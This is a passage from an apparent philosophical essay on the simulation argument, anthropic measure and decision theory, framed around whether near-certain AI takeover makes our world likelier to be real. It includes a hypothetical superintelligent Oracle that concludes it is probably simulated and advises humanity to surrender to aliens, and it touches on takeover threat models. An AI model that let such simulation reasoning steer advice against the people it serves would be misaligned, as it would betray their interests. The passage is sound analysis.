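That prior has to be very strong. Compare two worlds, each with one real civilisation that looks doomed and 1,000 simulated ones. In the first world, simulators skip doomed-looking civilisations, so all 1,000 look open. In the second, all 1,000 look doomed. Suppose we start out thinking the first world ten times as probable, and that we could be in any of the 1,001 civilisations. We then find that ours looks doomed. This had a 1 in 1,001 chance of happening in the first world and was certain in the second, so the odds go from 10 to 1 in favour of the first world to about 100 to 1 against it. We should then be about 99% sure that we are simulated.

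On this reasoning, the fact that a world looks doomed is evidence that simulators do not skip doomed worlds. Someone can avoid this conclusion by using the self-sampling assumption with a reference class that contains only people whose world looks doomed. What they see is then equally likely in both worlds, so the odds stay at 10 to 1, and they should be about 91% sure that they are real.

### How probable simulations are beforehand

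The astronomer David Kipping also starts from prior credences but gets a much lower probability. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, compares two hypotheses. On one, nobody ever runs simulations with conscious people in them. On the other, a single base civilisation runs some, some of those run more, and so on until there are N simulated realities. He gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. Our existence is certain on both, so it favours neither. The chance that we are simulated is then

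½ × N/(N + 1)

which stays just under 50% however large N is. With 1,000 simulated realities it is 49.95%. The result hardly changes when he takes into account that we have not run any such simulations ourselves. Kipping considers 50% the most generous figure possible, since the simulation hypothesis is more complex and might deserve a lower prior.

The result depends almost entirely on the prior. If the simulation hypothesis started at 90%, the result would be just under 90%. An even split depends on how one lists the possibilities. Kipping combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one, so the simulation hypothesis gets a prior of one half, but an even split among Bostrom's three alternatives would give it a third. The calculation also treats our existence as equally expected on both hypotheses, which the self-indication assumption rejects.

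Kipping's numbers are consistent with Thomas's theorem. They imply that if we are real, the chance that anyone ever runs these simulations is 1/(N + 2), or about 0.1% when N is 1,000. The expected ratio and the odds that we are simulated are then both slightly less than 1. The best reply to Kipping is that we have evidence about whether simulations are feasible and whether anyone would want them. If that evidence supports more than a 0.1% chance that anyone in base reality runs them, his even prior is too low.

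This also explains why Kipping thinks that running simulations ourselves would make it very likely that we are simulated. He starts out thinking that a real civilisation would almost never run them, so if we ran them, that would be strong evidence that we are simulated. With 100 simulated worlds that each run 100 more, the chance that we are simulated would rise from just under 50% to 99%. In the laboratory example, by contrast, the odds fell because we assumed that real people run simulations.

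Kipping's approach suits the takeover inference fairly well. If learning that takeover is nearly universal lowered our credence that anyone runs these simulations from 50% to 10%, the chance that we are simulated would fall to just under 10%. But lowering our credence this way requires evidence about AI-led and human-led successors everywhere, which near-certainty about takeover in our own world does not provide.

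The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would consider even a prior of one half far too high. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, he compares the idea that we are simulated with the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which fits all our observations so far but deserves almost no credence. If we are simulated, either our senses deceive us about tables and trees, or there is an outer layer of reality that we cannot reach, and he thinks we should not add such layers without need. He also argues that our experiences are evidence against simulation, because most programs that generated experiences would generate more fragmented and chaotic ones.

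Schwarz questions whether we are entitled to any view in advance about simulators' aims, in reply to the objection that they would want people to have coherent experiences. He also questions whether we can assume that anyone is running the computers, since they might have arisen through random fluctuations of matter. If he is right about aims, we are also not entitled to say that simulators skip doomed civilisations. Schwarz would still conclude that we are probably real, but the prospect of a takeover would not strengthen his argument.

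He also thinks the simulation argument undermines itself. If he had to choose, he would keep trusting our empirical methods and give up being indifferent about which observer we are.

The best reply draws on David Chalmers, who argues that tables and trees still exist in a suitable simulation, because things there play the same role in relation to one another and to our experiences. Our positive discoveries can then be true even if we are simulated, and only negative conclusions, such as that there is no further layer of reality, would be unreliable. Schwarz is not convinced, but he grants that if Chalmers is right and the evidence about computing is entirely positive, the argument doesn't undermine itself. He even allows that believing we are simulated on empirical grounds may be coherent, though he still finds it implausible.

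A large enough number of simulated people can also outweigh a low prior. Suppose any given simulated person is a thousand times less likely to be us than a real person is, and we divide by another thousand because most simulated experiences are chaotic. If there are a billion simulated people for every real one, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated. Schwarz can answer that all the simulated possibilities *together* deserve negligible credence, however many there are. But then no discovery about the number of simulations could change his mind much, which is hard to accept if we might one day run them ourselves.

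### Whether the ratio settles our credence

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, questions whether the number of simulated people should affect what we believe at all. She contrasts two kinds of uncertainty. People who wake without an alarm may not know what time it is, but a physical process determined when they woke, so they can use facts about sleep to estimate it. Someone with an exact duplicate who has the same experiences could know every physical fact about both and still not know which of the two they are, because no physical process put them into one body rather than the other.

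Adlam calls this second kind of uncertainty pure self-locating uncertainty, and argues that rationality doesn't require any particular credence in such cases. Even if most people with exactly our experiences are simulated, we may give either a high or a low credence to being simulated. Bostrom points out that most people would win if everyone bet on being simulated. Adlam replies that the bets one should make depend on one's goals, and one's goal need not be to maximise the number of winners. Shlegeris similarly holds that such probabilities are partly a matter of preference.

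Adlam thinks the takeover inference works only in its most extreme form, where simulators never run anyone with exactly our experiences. In that case, we can be certain that we are real. But if one in 1,000 people with exactly our experiences is simulated, she holds that no particular credence follows, so we don't have to be even close to certain that we are real.

The best reply is that exact duplicates are rare. Most simulated people in our situation would have different books, friends and evidence about AI. Adlam agrees that uncertainty about people who differ in such ways is not pure, and that evidence can often constrain it. She adds that we could then ask whether our own experiences are compatible with being simulated, without considering how many other people are simulated. But if our experiences are compatible with both being simulated and not being simulated, we still need to know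 how often each kind of world produces experiences like them. The ratio of simulated to unsimulated people among those who differ from us only in irrelevant ways is a natural guide, as a similar ratio was in Bostrom's gene example.

Adlam's distinction also makes trivial differences surprisingly important. If one duplicate sees a speck of light that the other doesn't, their uncertainty is no longer pure, and evidence about how the simulator works can constrain their credences. It is hard to see why the number of simulated people should matter only when there is a speck.

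## Weighting observers by measure

The simulated shares calculated so far nearly all come from counting people or planets. That is the simplest form of measure weighting, which gives a weight to everyone in a certain apparent situation and then sets

simulated share = simulated measure / (simulated measure + real measure)

Someone in that situation can use the result to work out what to expect if they ever learn whether they are simulated. Müller (2024) proposes an approach to physics, Algorithmic Idealism, that starts from what one should expect to experience next instead of from what is true of the world.

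In an infinite universe, counting observers gives no definite ratio. A common solution, as David Matolcsi explains in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, is to weight every moment of every observer's life so that the weights add up to 1. There are many ways to do this, and they can give very different results even in a small finite case.

### One case under several measures

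Suppose the people of a real civilisation spend ten years in our apparent situation. A simulator runs four slightly different simulations of the last year, each with as many people as the real civilisation. To guard against errors, it runs each simulation on three processors that stay exactly in step. The simulations run a thousand times faster than real time, so a simulated year takes about nine hours.

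| What the measure counts | Simulated | Real | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Physical copies of people | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| Years, as the people experience them | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Years, by a clock outside the computer | 0.004 | 10 | 0.04% |
| Description length, if each simulation takes five more bits to locate | 0.125 | 1 | 11% |
| Description length, if each simulation takes five fewer bits to locate | 128 | 1 | 99% |

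Counting people and counting experienced years give different answers because the real people live through nine years that nobody simulates. The two counts agree for someone who knows the date, since four people in five are simulated in the last year and nobody is before that. The outside clock seems the wrong way to measure simulated time, because the computer's speed doesn't affect what the simulated people experience.

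Description length comes from algorithmic probability. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular n-bit program is 2^−n. Algorithmic probability adds up these chances for all the programs that produce a given output, which favours outputs with short descriptions. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) applies the idea to minds. Describing the state of a human brain directly might take petabytes, but a far shorter program can compute the history of the universe from the laws of physics and then find the right brain in it. An observer's measure therefore depends on how simple the laws of their universe are and how many bits it takes to locate the observer within it. Wei Dai came up with a version of this view called UDASSA, but he explains in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* that he later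 moved away from it.

Nobody can work out these lengths in practice. They also depend on the programming language, because its designer can give anything a short name. Changing the language changes the weights by at most a constant factor, but Matolcsi notes in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) that this doesn't help much when evidence is limited. In the table, a change of ten bits turns 11% into 99%. He also finds it odd that an observer's location should affect their measure. A friend of his who accepts the theory once said that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls, because a conspicuous object nearby makes us easier to locate.

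### When a simulated history forks

Suppose one real history and one simulated history run side by side, with equal populations, until a decisive moment when the simulator forks the simulated one into 100 copies. By head count, the simulated share of observers is 1/2 before the fork and 100/101, about 99%, after it.

The people in these histories don't notice the fork. If they knew the simulator's plan and the exact time, they would be 50% sure at 11:59 that they are simulated and 99% sure at 12:01, though they would have learned only that two minutes had passed.

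We can avoid the jump by conserving measure, so that each of the 100 copies inherits a hundredth of the measure of the history it came from. Each copy then has 1/200 of the total, and the simulated share stays at 1/2. Weighting by description length has roughly this effect, because picking out one copy among 100 takes about log₂(100) = 6.6 extra bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 100. A simulator that forks runs to save computing also gives each of k copies a weight of 1/k, but it does so to estimate correctly what happens in real civilisations. The people in the copies are asking a different question, which is where they are, and 100 of the 101 places they could be are simulated.

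The takeover inference depends on whether observers are counted by head or weighted by measure. Suppose simulators start one run for each real history, doomed or open, and at the decisive moment fork only the open runs, each into 99. By head count, the simulated share after that moment is 99% in open histories and 50% in doomed ones, so people who learn that takeover is certain should become much less confident that they are simulated. If forking conserves measure, the share is 50% in both, and the news makes no difference. The inference then holds only if simulators neglect doomed civilisations when choosing which runs to start.

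Simulators might also merge copies back together. Matolcsi guesses that while he is writing about the simulation hypothesis, he is most likely in a fork that simulates little besides himself. Simulators might want to know in detail what young civilisations think about the hypothesis, so they would run many versions of the moments when someone considers it. They would then end most of those versions and merge one, chosen at random, back into a simulation of the whole Earth. His credence therefore depends on what he is doing, and on a beach he would put the chance of being in such a small simulation below 50%.

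In the example, the simulated share of observers, by head count, falls from 100/101 back to 1/2 after a merger. But nobody has moved from a simulation to base reality, so someone who was 99% sure of being simulated during the fork has no obvious reason to become less sure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turns this difficulty into a method for winning the lottery in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). A person who exists as a computer program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and pauses before the draw. The draw is a quantum event, so the ticket wins in some branch of history. If it wins, a trillion copies of the person wake up, experience winning for ten seconds, and merge again. If it loses, one copy wakes up. By head count, the winning experiences outnumber the losing ones by about 1,000 to one, so the person should expect to wake up a winner.

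When Yudkowsky put this to him, Bostrom suggested that the person should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. That breaks an ordinary rule of probability, because anyone who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won after fifteen. Quantum branching avoids the problem by conserving measure. A branch that splits into a trillion and merges again has the same total measure throughout. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable but sees no clear way to write a similar rule for minds on computers, where the number of processors can rise or fall and processors can switch from one set of minds to another.

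### Whether identical people count more than once

Counting each distinct experience only once would not reliably stop these tricks. The three processors in step would count as one, as would the 100 forks while they stayed identical. But the simulated share would jump to 99% as soon as each fork contained a slightly different pattern of dust. Yudkowsky points out that the lottery trick would also still work if each of the trillion copies noticed a different small detail and forgot it before merging.

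Counting identical observers only once also takes away a reason to trust our memories. In a large enough universe, random movements of matter will somewhere produce a brain in exactly the same state as ours, with false memories of an orderly past. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. We would like to say that nearly all brains in this state formed in the ordinary way, but we can't if identical brains count as one.

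In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Dai gives an example that points the other way. Suppose you are going to be tortured in an hour. Should you make as many copies of yourself as possible, none of whom will be tortured, to lower your expectation of torture? If you and your copies all count equally, making 99 copies lowers that expectation to 1%, although the same amount of torture takes place.

Histories may also share only part of their past. If a simulation forks into 100 copies after twenty years and each copy runs for one more, the simulator has run 20 + 100 = 120 simulated years, compared with 21 real ones. For someone who does not know the date, the simulated share is then 85%. Treating the copies as 100 separate histories of 21 years each would raise it to 99%. Counting the shared years once seems right, because the simulator ran them, and the people in them lived them, only once.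 For people who know that the fork has already happened, the simulated share is still 100/101.

Matolcsi thinks that how much copies count is partly a value judgement. His later essay uses a standard puzzle in which researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she has no preference.

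If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating and forgetting one, then

1/2 = p/2 + (1/2) × 2p

which gives p = 1/3. If two are no better than one, she only cares whether she gets at least one, so

1/2 = p/2 + (1/2) × (1 − (1 − p)²)

and p is about 0.382. Someone who thinks that the second chocolate adds a little should have a probability in between. Two people could therefore agree about the coin, the drug and the number of wakings and still disagree about the probability, because they value repeated experiences differently.

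### Simulators who set out to mislead

Anyone with enough computers can change what a head count implies about people in our situation. Simulators might run simulations to make people elsewhere conclude that they are probably simulated, rather than to learn anything.

Matolcsi describes how this could go wrong in a scenario where humanity builds a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would approve.

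But the Oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. A short simulation of an Oracle answering one important question needs little computing, and a decision this important is rare in base reality. There could be millions of simulated cases for each real one, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that contains only itself and its observations. It decides that the most likely simulators want to influence Oracles in base reality. Because the aliens' values are common among civilisations and human values are unusual, most simulators would prefer the aliens to win. They would show the Oracle an approving President if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war. The Oracle therefore predicts that advice to give in is more likely to lead to approval.

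Very few simulations may be enough. Say that in base reality the President approves 90% of the time after a war and 20% of the time after giving in. Simulators differ in what they want, so the simulated President approves after a war in 40% of simulations and after giving in in 60%. With N simulations for each real case, the Oracle's probabilities of approval are

war: (0.9 + 0.4N)/(1 + N)

giving in: (0.2 + 0.6N)/(1 + N)

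Giving in has the higher probability once N is more than 3.5, so four simulations are enough to reverse the advice.

The humans have no reason to agree with the Oracle about whether they are in a simulation. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet is about to pass to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle answers that he would be right if he existed outside the one sentence it heard from him. If all the simulations contain only an Oracle, then almost all Oracles, by measure, are simulated and no farmers are, so both have applied measure weighting correctly to their own apparent situations.

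Simulators could manipulate other measures in similar ways. If measure depends on description length, they might need only one simulation, as long as a very short program could locate it. The argument first appeared in this form, as a criticism of using algorithmic probability to make predictions. A measure that counts experienced time would favour simulators who ran their simulations for longer.

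This is a serious problem for anyone who acts on such predictions, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. If a forger floods a market with fake coins, he controls what fraction are genuine, but a buyer should still believe that most are fake. Similarly, if somebody really has made a million copies of the Oracle, an Oracle that predicts it will see what most of the copies will see is not making an obvious error. The humans' mistake may have been to ask for that prediction and then treat it as advice.

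Dai had suggested a different design two decades earlier. In *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), he describes an oracle with no experiences, built to serve a goal such as social welfare. It first locates every instance of itself that has significant measure and is considering the same question. It then judges an answer by what would follow if all of them gave it, without deciding which of them it is. This design still needs a measure to determine which instances are significant.

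### Whether measure is a fact

This leaves open whether one measure is correct. In a finite world, the number of simulated people is an ordinary fact, but the dispute is over whether there is also a fact about how much each person, or each possible world, should count.

Dai set out four positions in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). On the first, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others, and a world's probability is how real it is, sometimes called its "reality fluid". On the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability expresses how much one cares about it.

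Dai thinks these positions all share the problem of arbitrariness. The weights must be set before we observe anything, so they can't be based on evidence. A rule such as algorithmic probability only moves the arbitrary choice to the programming language. Dai leans towards the fourth position because he thinks people can reasonably hold arbitrary values but not arbitrary beliefs.

One commenter objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Dai asked whether the commenter, given conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real, would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about simple, lawful worlds. The commenter called this a good point but wasn't fully persuaded, because wishing had never worked in the past, which seemed to be evidence about which world was the real one.

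Shlegeris thinks the distribution over universes is a matter of preference, which is close to Dai's fourth position. In the podcast, he says that Yudkowsky instead believes "reality juice" is real, and is much less convinced that every mathematically possible universe exists. Shlegeris admits he does not fully understand Yudkowsky's argument.

Yudkowsky's own statement is more tentative. He believes there is something to discover about measure, but doesn't claim to know what it is. In *Mixed Reference* (2012), he argues that every meaningful statement should eventually turn out to be about some mixture of physical facts and logic. "Degree of realness" is neither, and he calls it "magical-reality-fluid" until he has a proper account. He keeps the concept because making more copies of people does seem to give more reason to expect their experiences, and because without it he could not say that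 lawful copies of him are more common than Boltzmann brains.

The best evidence for a real measure comes from quantum mechanics, where the results of many measurements occur in the proportions that the theory's measure predicts. A commenter under *The Anthropic Trilemma* argues that nobody can change these proportions by deciding to care only about the copies of themselves who see a quantum coin land heads. In a 2001 exchange, *relevance of the real measure*, the programmer Hal Finney similarly told Dai that measure governs what people will experience, and that Dai therefore could not set it as he liked.

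The evidence for quantum measure does not extend easily to simulations. We have long records of quantum measurements but none of people finding out whether they were simulated, and quantum branching has no counterpart to adding processors. Someone could accept that quantum measure is a fact and still think there is no fact about whether three processors running the same program in step contain one person or three.

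### What is left of "we are probably simulated"

For a realist, the sentence is a factual claim, which makes the takeover inference factual too. The sentence is true if simulated people make up more than half of the real measure of people in our situation. Even with a complete list of simulations, we could be wrong about it if we used the wrong measure.

If probabilities are degrees of caring, a statement about how likely we are to be simulated describes the speaker's values as well as the world. Suppose one possible world has no simulations of people like us, and another has 99 simulated people for each real one. Someone who cares equally about the two worlds, and divides each world's weight evenly among the people in it who share our situation, assigns a 49.5% probability to being simulated. Someone who cares nine times as much about the second world assigns 89%. They agree on every fact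 about both worlds, and on this view neither is mistaken. But they can still criticise a person who gives almost no weight to simulated people but says that simulated people's suffering matters as much as anyone's.

Matolcsi goes further and declines to give any probability of being simulated. He would rather know which bet or decision the question is about. For everyday matters, he imagines a bet whose prize is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away, so that nothing on Earth affects its value. When the bet is on whether we are simulated, he can't tell whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. This is one way to understand Greenblatt's remark that "we're probably in a simulation" is not a well-specified claim.

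Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, describes a case in which knowing the number of copies does not settle how to bet. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer. He throws a fair ten-sided die, asks you whether it landed on zero, and will support your family if you are right. If it landed on zero, he runs 91 copies of you, all of whom give the same answer; otherwise he runs one. If you weight copies by head count, the odds in favour of zero are 0.1 × 91 to 0.9 × 1, so you should be 91% sure. But if you say "zero", your family gets the support in only one throw out of ten, however many copies of you are right.

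## Weighting simulations by importance

In Dai's case of the ten-sided die, the scientist supports the family at most once per throw. Suppose he instead gave a pleasant hour to every copy who was right. Answering "zero" would then produce 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 pleasant hours per throw on average, and answering "not zero" only 0.9. The number of copies is the same in both versions, but the best answer changes from "not zero" to "zero" because the effects of each answer differ between the versions.

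Under importance weighting, we choose the policy with the best total effect across all the places where someone carries it out. A policy is a rule for what to do given what one sees. If a real person and a thousand simulated people see the same things and reason in the same way, they all carry out the same policy, so we count the effects of all their actions.

### Measure multiplied by stakes

For each situation i that we might be in, let m_i be its measure and v_i(a) the value that act a produces there. Then

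EV(a) = Σ m_i × v_i(a)

and we should choose the act with the highest EV. In comparing two acts, only the difference between their values in each situation matters. That difference is what is at stake there.

Suppose that the same decision comes up in base reality and in 999 simulations, each with a measure of 1. The right choice gains one unit of value in each simulation, because the simulation will soon end, and 1,000,000 units in base reality, because the choice shapes the whole future. Although simulations make up 99.9% of the measure, about 99.9% of the value at stake (1,000,000 of 1,000,999 units) is in base reality. If one act is better in base reality and the other is better in the simulations, we should choose the first, even though almost everyone making the choice is simulated.

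Measure still counts under this rule, so what simulators choose to run still matters. With ten million simulations instead of 999, the simulations would carry about 91% of the weight and the decision would be reversed. Tomasik's *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* addresses the separate question of how large the stakes actually are in each place.

The formula is also compatible with ordinary expected-value reasoning. Dividing each measure by the total of 1,000 gives a credence, and averaging the values using those credences gives EV(a)/1,000, which ranks the acts in the same order. It is a mistake to act as if we were certain to be wherever we most probably are.

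Matolcsi thinks this mistake caused most of the harm in his story of the Oracle, which advised humanity to surrender territory because it was probably in a simulation. The humans asked for a probability, but they cared about the probability weighted by the importance of the decision. In the earlier numerical example, four simulations per real case were enough to reverse the advice. If a good outcome in base reality is worth a million times as much as one in a short simulation, reversing it takes more than 3.5 million simulations per real case.

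A manipulator can change someone's credence far more easily than their expected values. Matolcsi points out that recreating people in a tiny simulation gives them almost nothing to care about. Simulators who offer a large simulation, or rewards outside it, give them something they value, and he calls that "a fair deal".

He applies the rule to himself. He suspected he was in a small simulation and thought he might well see a message of thanks in the sky as it ended, but he would have turned down a $100 bet on seeing one because he could not spend the winnings. He bets almost as if he were in base reality, with a small allowance for simulations whose results might influence their simulators. He accepts that a large simulation could matter more than a base reality with few resources, but expects base realities to control far more resources in total.

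### What Greenblatt might mean by "importance"

In the podcast, Greenblatt says we should weight simulations by their importance but doesn't define the word. It could mean a simulation's stakes, its sampling weight or how much it interests the simulator.

Measuring importance by stakes fits his reason, that we should act to influence the future overall. A simulation is important in this sense if what people do in it makes a large difference to that future, either inside the simulation or through what the simulator learns.

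Reading "importance" as sampling weight also fits, because the remark comes straight after a discussion of importance sampling. A run with a high sampling weight stands for many real histories, so it has a large effect on the simulator's estimate. If a simulated person's choices matter only through that estimate, the sampling weight helps determine their stakes, and the two readings agree.

Greenblatt used "important" to mean interesting to simulators in a different remark. When he and Shlegeris were discussing whether we should expect to be near even odds of takeover, he called that the "more important region", meaning the one where simulators would look. But he can't be recommending that we weight by this kind of importance, because simulators already run more of what interests them, so the measure of simulated people reflects that interest. If open planets got five times as many runs as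 doomed ones because they were five times as interesting, weighting by interest again would give them 25 times the weight. That would strengthen the takeover inference, which Greenblatt wants to resist.

### How oversampling cancels

Greenblatt also claims that a simulator's sampling methods should not change how we act. The two-planet example shows why this could be true. It has 166 doomed runs, each with a sampling weight of about 3.0, and 834 open runs, each with a weight of about 0.6.

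Suppose that people on doomed planets adopt a policy that lowers their chance of takeover from 99% to 98%. In 166 runs, this prevents 1.66 takeovers on average. Each counts as about three, so the estimated rate falls by 5 in 1,000, or half a percentage point. If people on open planets lower their chance from 50% to 49%, they prevent an average of 8.34 takeovers in 834 runs. Each counts as about 0.6, so the estimate again falls by half a percentage point. With these weights, each kind of planet counts as 500 runs, as if the simulator had favoured neither.

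The same thing happens with any allocation. Let f be a kind's true frequency and q its share of the runs. The sampling weight is f/q, so the kind's total influence on the estimate is q × f/q = f. A simulated person is five times as likely to be on an open planet as on a doomed one, but each run of a doomed planet has five times the effect on the estimate. The effects of forking and random early stopping also cancel, because their weights leave each history's average influence unchanged.

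This supports Greenblatt's claim only if the simulator corrects properly. A simulator that only counted takeovers would give the people on open planets five times as much influence as the people on doomed ones. Greenblatt says we won't be able to exploit simulators' errors and should instead make what they infer as beneficial as possible from our point of view. People who can't tell whether they are simulated would find such errors hard to exploit anyway. If they decided to behave generously to impress a simulator, their real counterparts would do the same, so the simulator would be right to conclude that the real people are generous.

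The simulator must also simulate each kind of planet at least occasionally. If it assumes that takeover is certain on doomed planets and never simulates one, what people do there cannot affect its estimate, so their choices matter only on the real planets.

Finally, the claim requires that simulated people's influence run only through the simulator's estimate. A policy that makes a year of life more pleasant for everyone on a planet does so on 834 simulated open planets and only 166 simulated doomed ones, and no sampling weight corrects for that. Anyone who cares about simulated people's experiences has to count them without weights. The same applies if the simulator rewards people for what they do, or if they can affect the outside world in some other way. Greenblatt's claim is therefore sound for someone who aims to influence the long-term future through what a careful simulator learns,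 but it doesn't cover everything a simulated person might care about.

### Choosing the policy before looking

The cancellation treats all the runs of a kind as acting together, as updateless decision theory does. Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 13, 2009, five months after Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose what to output.

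*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) gives a formal version. Before it looks at X, the algorithm considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is how good the history is. The algorithm picks the mapping with the highest total. It reads X only after making this choice, then returns whatever the mapping prescribes.

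Suppose our world can look doomed or open, and in each case we can work on preventing takeover or do something else. This gives four mappings from how the world looks to what we do, such as "work on it if the world looks open, and do something else if it looks doomed". We calculate the value of each mapping across all histories, real and simulated. If we then see that our world looks doomed, we learn which part of the chosen mapping applies to us, but we don't change the weights of the histories.

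The takeover inference has no separate role in this procedure. We never become more confident that we are real and then act on that confidence. How often simulators run worlds that look doomed does matter, because the mapping takes effect wherever someone sees such a world, but the calculation already includes that frequency.

The EV formula is a simplified version of this one. It works when the effects in different places can be added up. If what happens in one place depends on what people do in another, we have to compare whole policies.

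### Deciding without a credence

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) applies the same approach to cases in which people don't know which of several copies they are. Armstrong calls his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. It uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the person's values and the fact that identical people in identical positions decide alike. It doesn't require a credence about which copy the person is.

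His main example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, with its one waking after heads and two after tails. At each waking, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Before the experiment, she works out the most that she would want to pay. If she always buys at a price of £x and cares about her total winnings, she expects

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, about 67p. If she instead treats the two wakings as two people and cares about their average winnings, she expects ½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x, and should pay no more than 50p. These are the prices we would expect from someone with a credence in tails of 2/3 or 1/2. But she has not used any such credence, and the difference comes entirely from what she values.

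The limit is harder to determine for selfish people. Suppose each waking belongs to a different copy, and a copy cares only about her own winnings. If she counts the case where the coin lands heads and the researchers create the other copy instead of her, and values it at zero, her limit is 67p. If she identifies with whichever copy exists after heads, her limit is 50p. Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and Matolcsi suspects that caring about "this me" but not the other copies may be incoherent.

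Someone who uses credences can still reach the right price, as long as they don't count the second coupon twice. The table gives the highest price for someone who cares about total winnings.

| Credence in tails | What she counts as the result of her choice | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Her own purchase | 67p |
| 1/2 | Every purchase made after this toss | 67p |
| 2/3 | Every purchase made after this toss | 80p |
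| 1/2 | Her own purchase | 50p |

Paying up to 80p is a mistake, because at a price of 75p she would lose an average of 12.5p per toss. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her credence and again in her winnings. If she pays no more than 50p, she counts it in neither and turns down profitable coupons. It is easy to double-count simulations in the same way. If we raise our credence in being simulated because there are many copies of us, and then also credit our choice with what all those copies do, we exaggerate how much the simulations matter.

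Armstrong's approach also makes an earlier result less strange. Under the self-indication assumption, a one-in-a-million chance that each civilisation runs a billion simulations of people like us makes the odds about 1,000 to one that we are simulated. Suppose everyone in our situation can buy a coupon that pays £1 if these simulations exist. Two buyers can agree that the chance of this is one in a million and still value the coupon differently. One who cares about everyone's total winnings should pay up to about 99.9p, because there would be a billion winners if the simulations exist, while one who cares about average winnings should pay no more than a ten-thousandth of a penny.

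Armstrong presents the theory as a practical proposal, not as the ideal decision theory. It is easiest to apply to identical people. If people differ, each may want a different joint policy, and the theory needs a fair way to divide the gains, which Armstrong assumes but doesn't provide. However, the theory still works in a universe with infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, whereas the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions break down there.

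### Nesov on worlds and locations

Vladimir Nesov makes a more radical proposal in the comments under *Our Reality*. He thinks we should weigh possible worlds, and that it makes no sense to assign a probability to being at a particular place within a world. One world may contain many instances of a person's mind, but they act together to shape it, so we shouldn't count that world once for each instance.

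Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. One has no simulations, and the people in it make a decision with stakes of 100. The other has no real people like us, but a simulator runs 1,000 simulations of us, averages the results and makes a single decision, also with stakes of 100. The two worlds matter equally, because the 1,000 simulations jointly influence one decision and each contributes a thousandth of its stakes. Head count alone would make the second world seem a thousand times as important, since it contains 1,000 of the 1,001 places where we might be.

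The EV formula gives the same answer if we set v_i to 0.1 for each simulation. It gives the wrong answer only if we assign each one the full 100. Nesov's warning is therefore compatible with the formula, and it doesn't imply that we should ignore the number of simulated people. If the simulator gave each simulation a happy century, the second world would contain 1,000 happy centuries, and its value should reflect all of them.

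Nesov also holds that base reality is what he should care about, at least for now. He argues that even an exact simulation of someone may be irrelevant to their decisions, just as it would be irrelevant if somebody wrote down a large number that happened to encode their mind. This is a claim about values, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

One commenter replied that if aliens are simulating a merely possible civilisation, base reality may contain no copy of us, and all that would then matter is what we want the simulators to conclude. The same commenter thought that even a small chance of escaping from a simulation, perhaps by negotiating with its owners, could be worth more than anything we could do in a base reality where we will probably go extinct. Nesov can accept the form of this reasoning, since it compares what our choices would achieve in each world, so the dispute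 is over how much they would achieve. Another commenter thought that a simulation would be most useful if it had the same physics as base reality, in which case we should follow roughly the same policy whether or not we are simulated.

### Whether this changes the subject

One can fairly object that importance weighting is a rule for action, so it can't refute a claim about belief such as the takeover inference. In the example with 999 simulations, 99.9% of the people making the decision are simulated, and the rule is consistent with this.

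Importance weights also cannot serve as a new kind of credence, because they change with the decision. When the people in that example decide how to shape the future, 99.9% of the weight lies in base reality. If they then decide whether to take a painkiller, which would relieve the same headache in all 1,000 places, the stakes are equal in each place. Only 0.1% of the weight then lies in base reality, although their evidence about where they are has not changed.

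So Greenblatt's argument does not show that measure weighting gives the wrong answer to someone who only wants to know where they are.

Armstrong would reply that there may be no right answer to that question. We usually test a credence against long-run frequencies, but over many repetitions of the Sleeping Beauty experiment, the coin lands tails in half of the experiments, while two thirds of her wakings follow tails. No fact about the coin determines which frequency her credence should match. Once we know what she wants, we can tell her what to do without settling which credence is right. Someone may still be curious about where they are even if nothing they do depends on it, but it is then less clear what would make one credence better than another.

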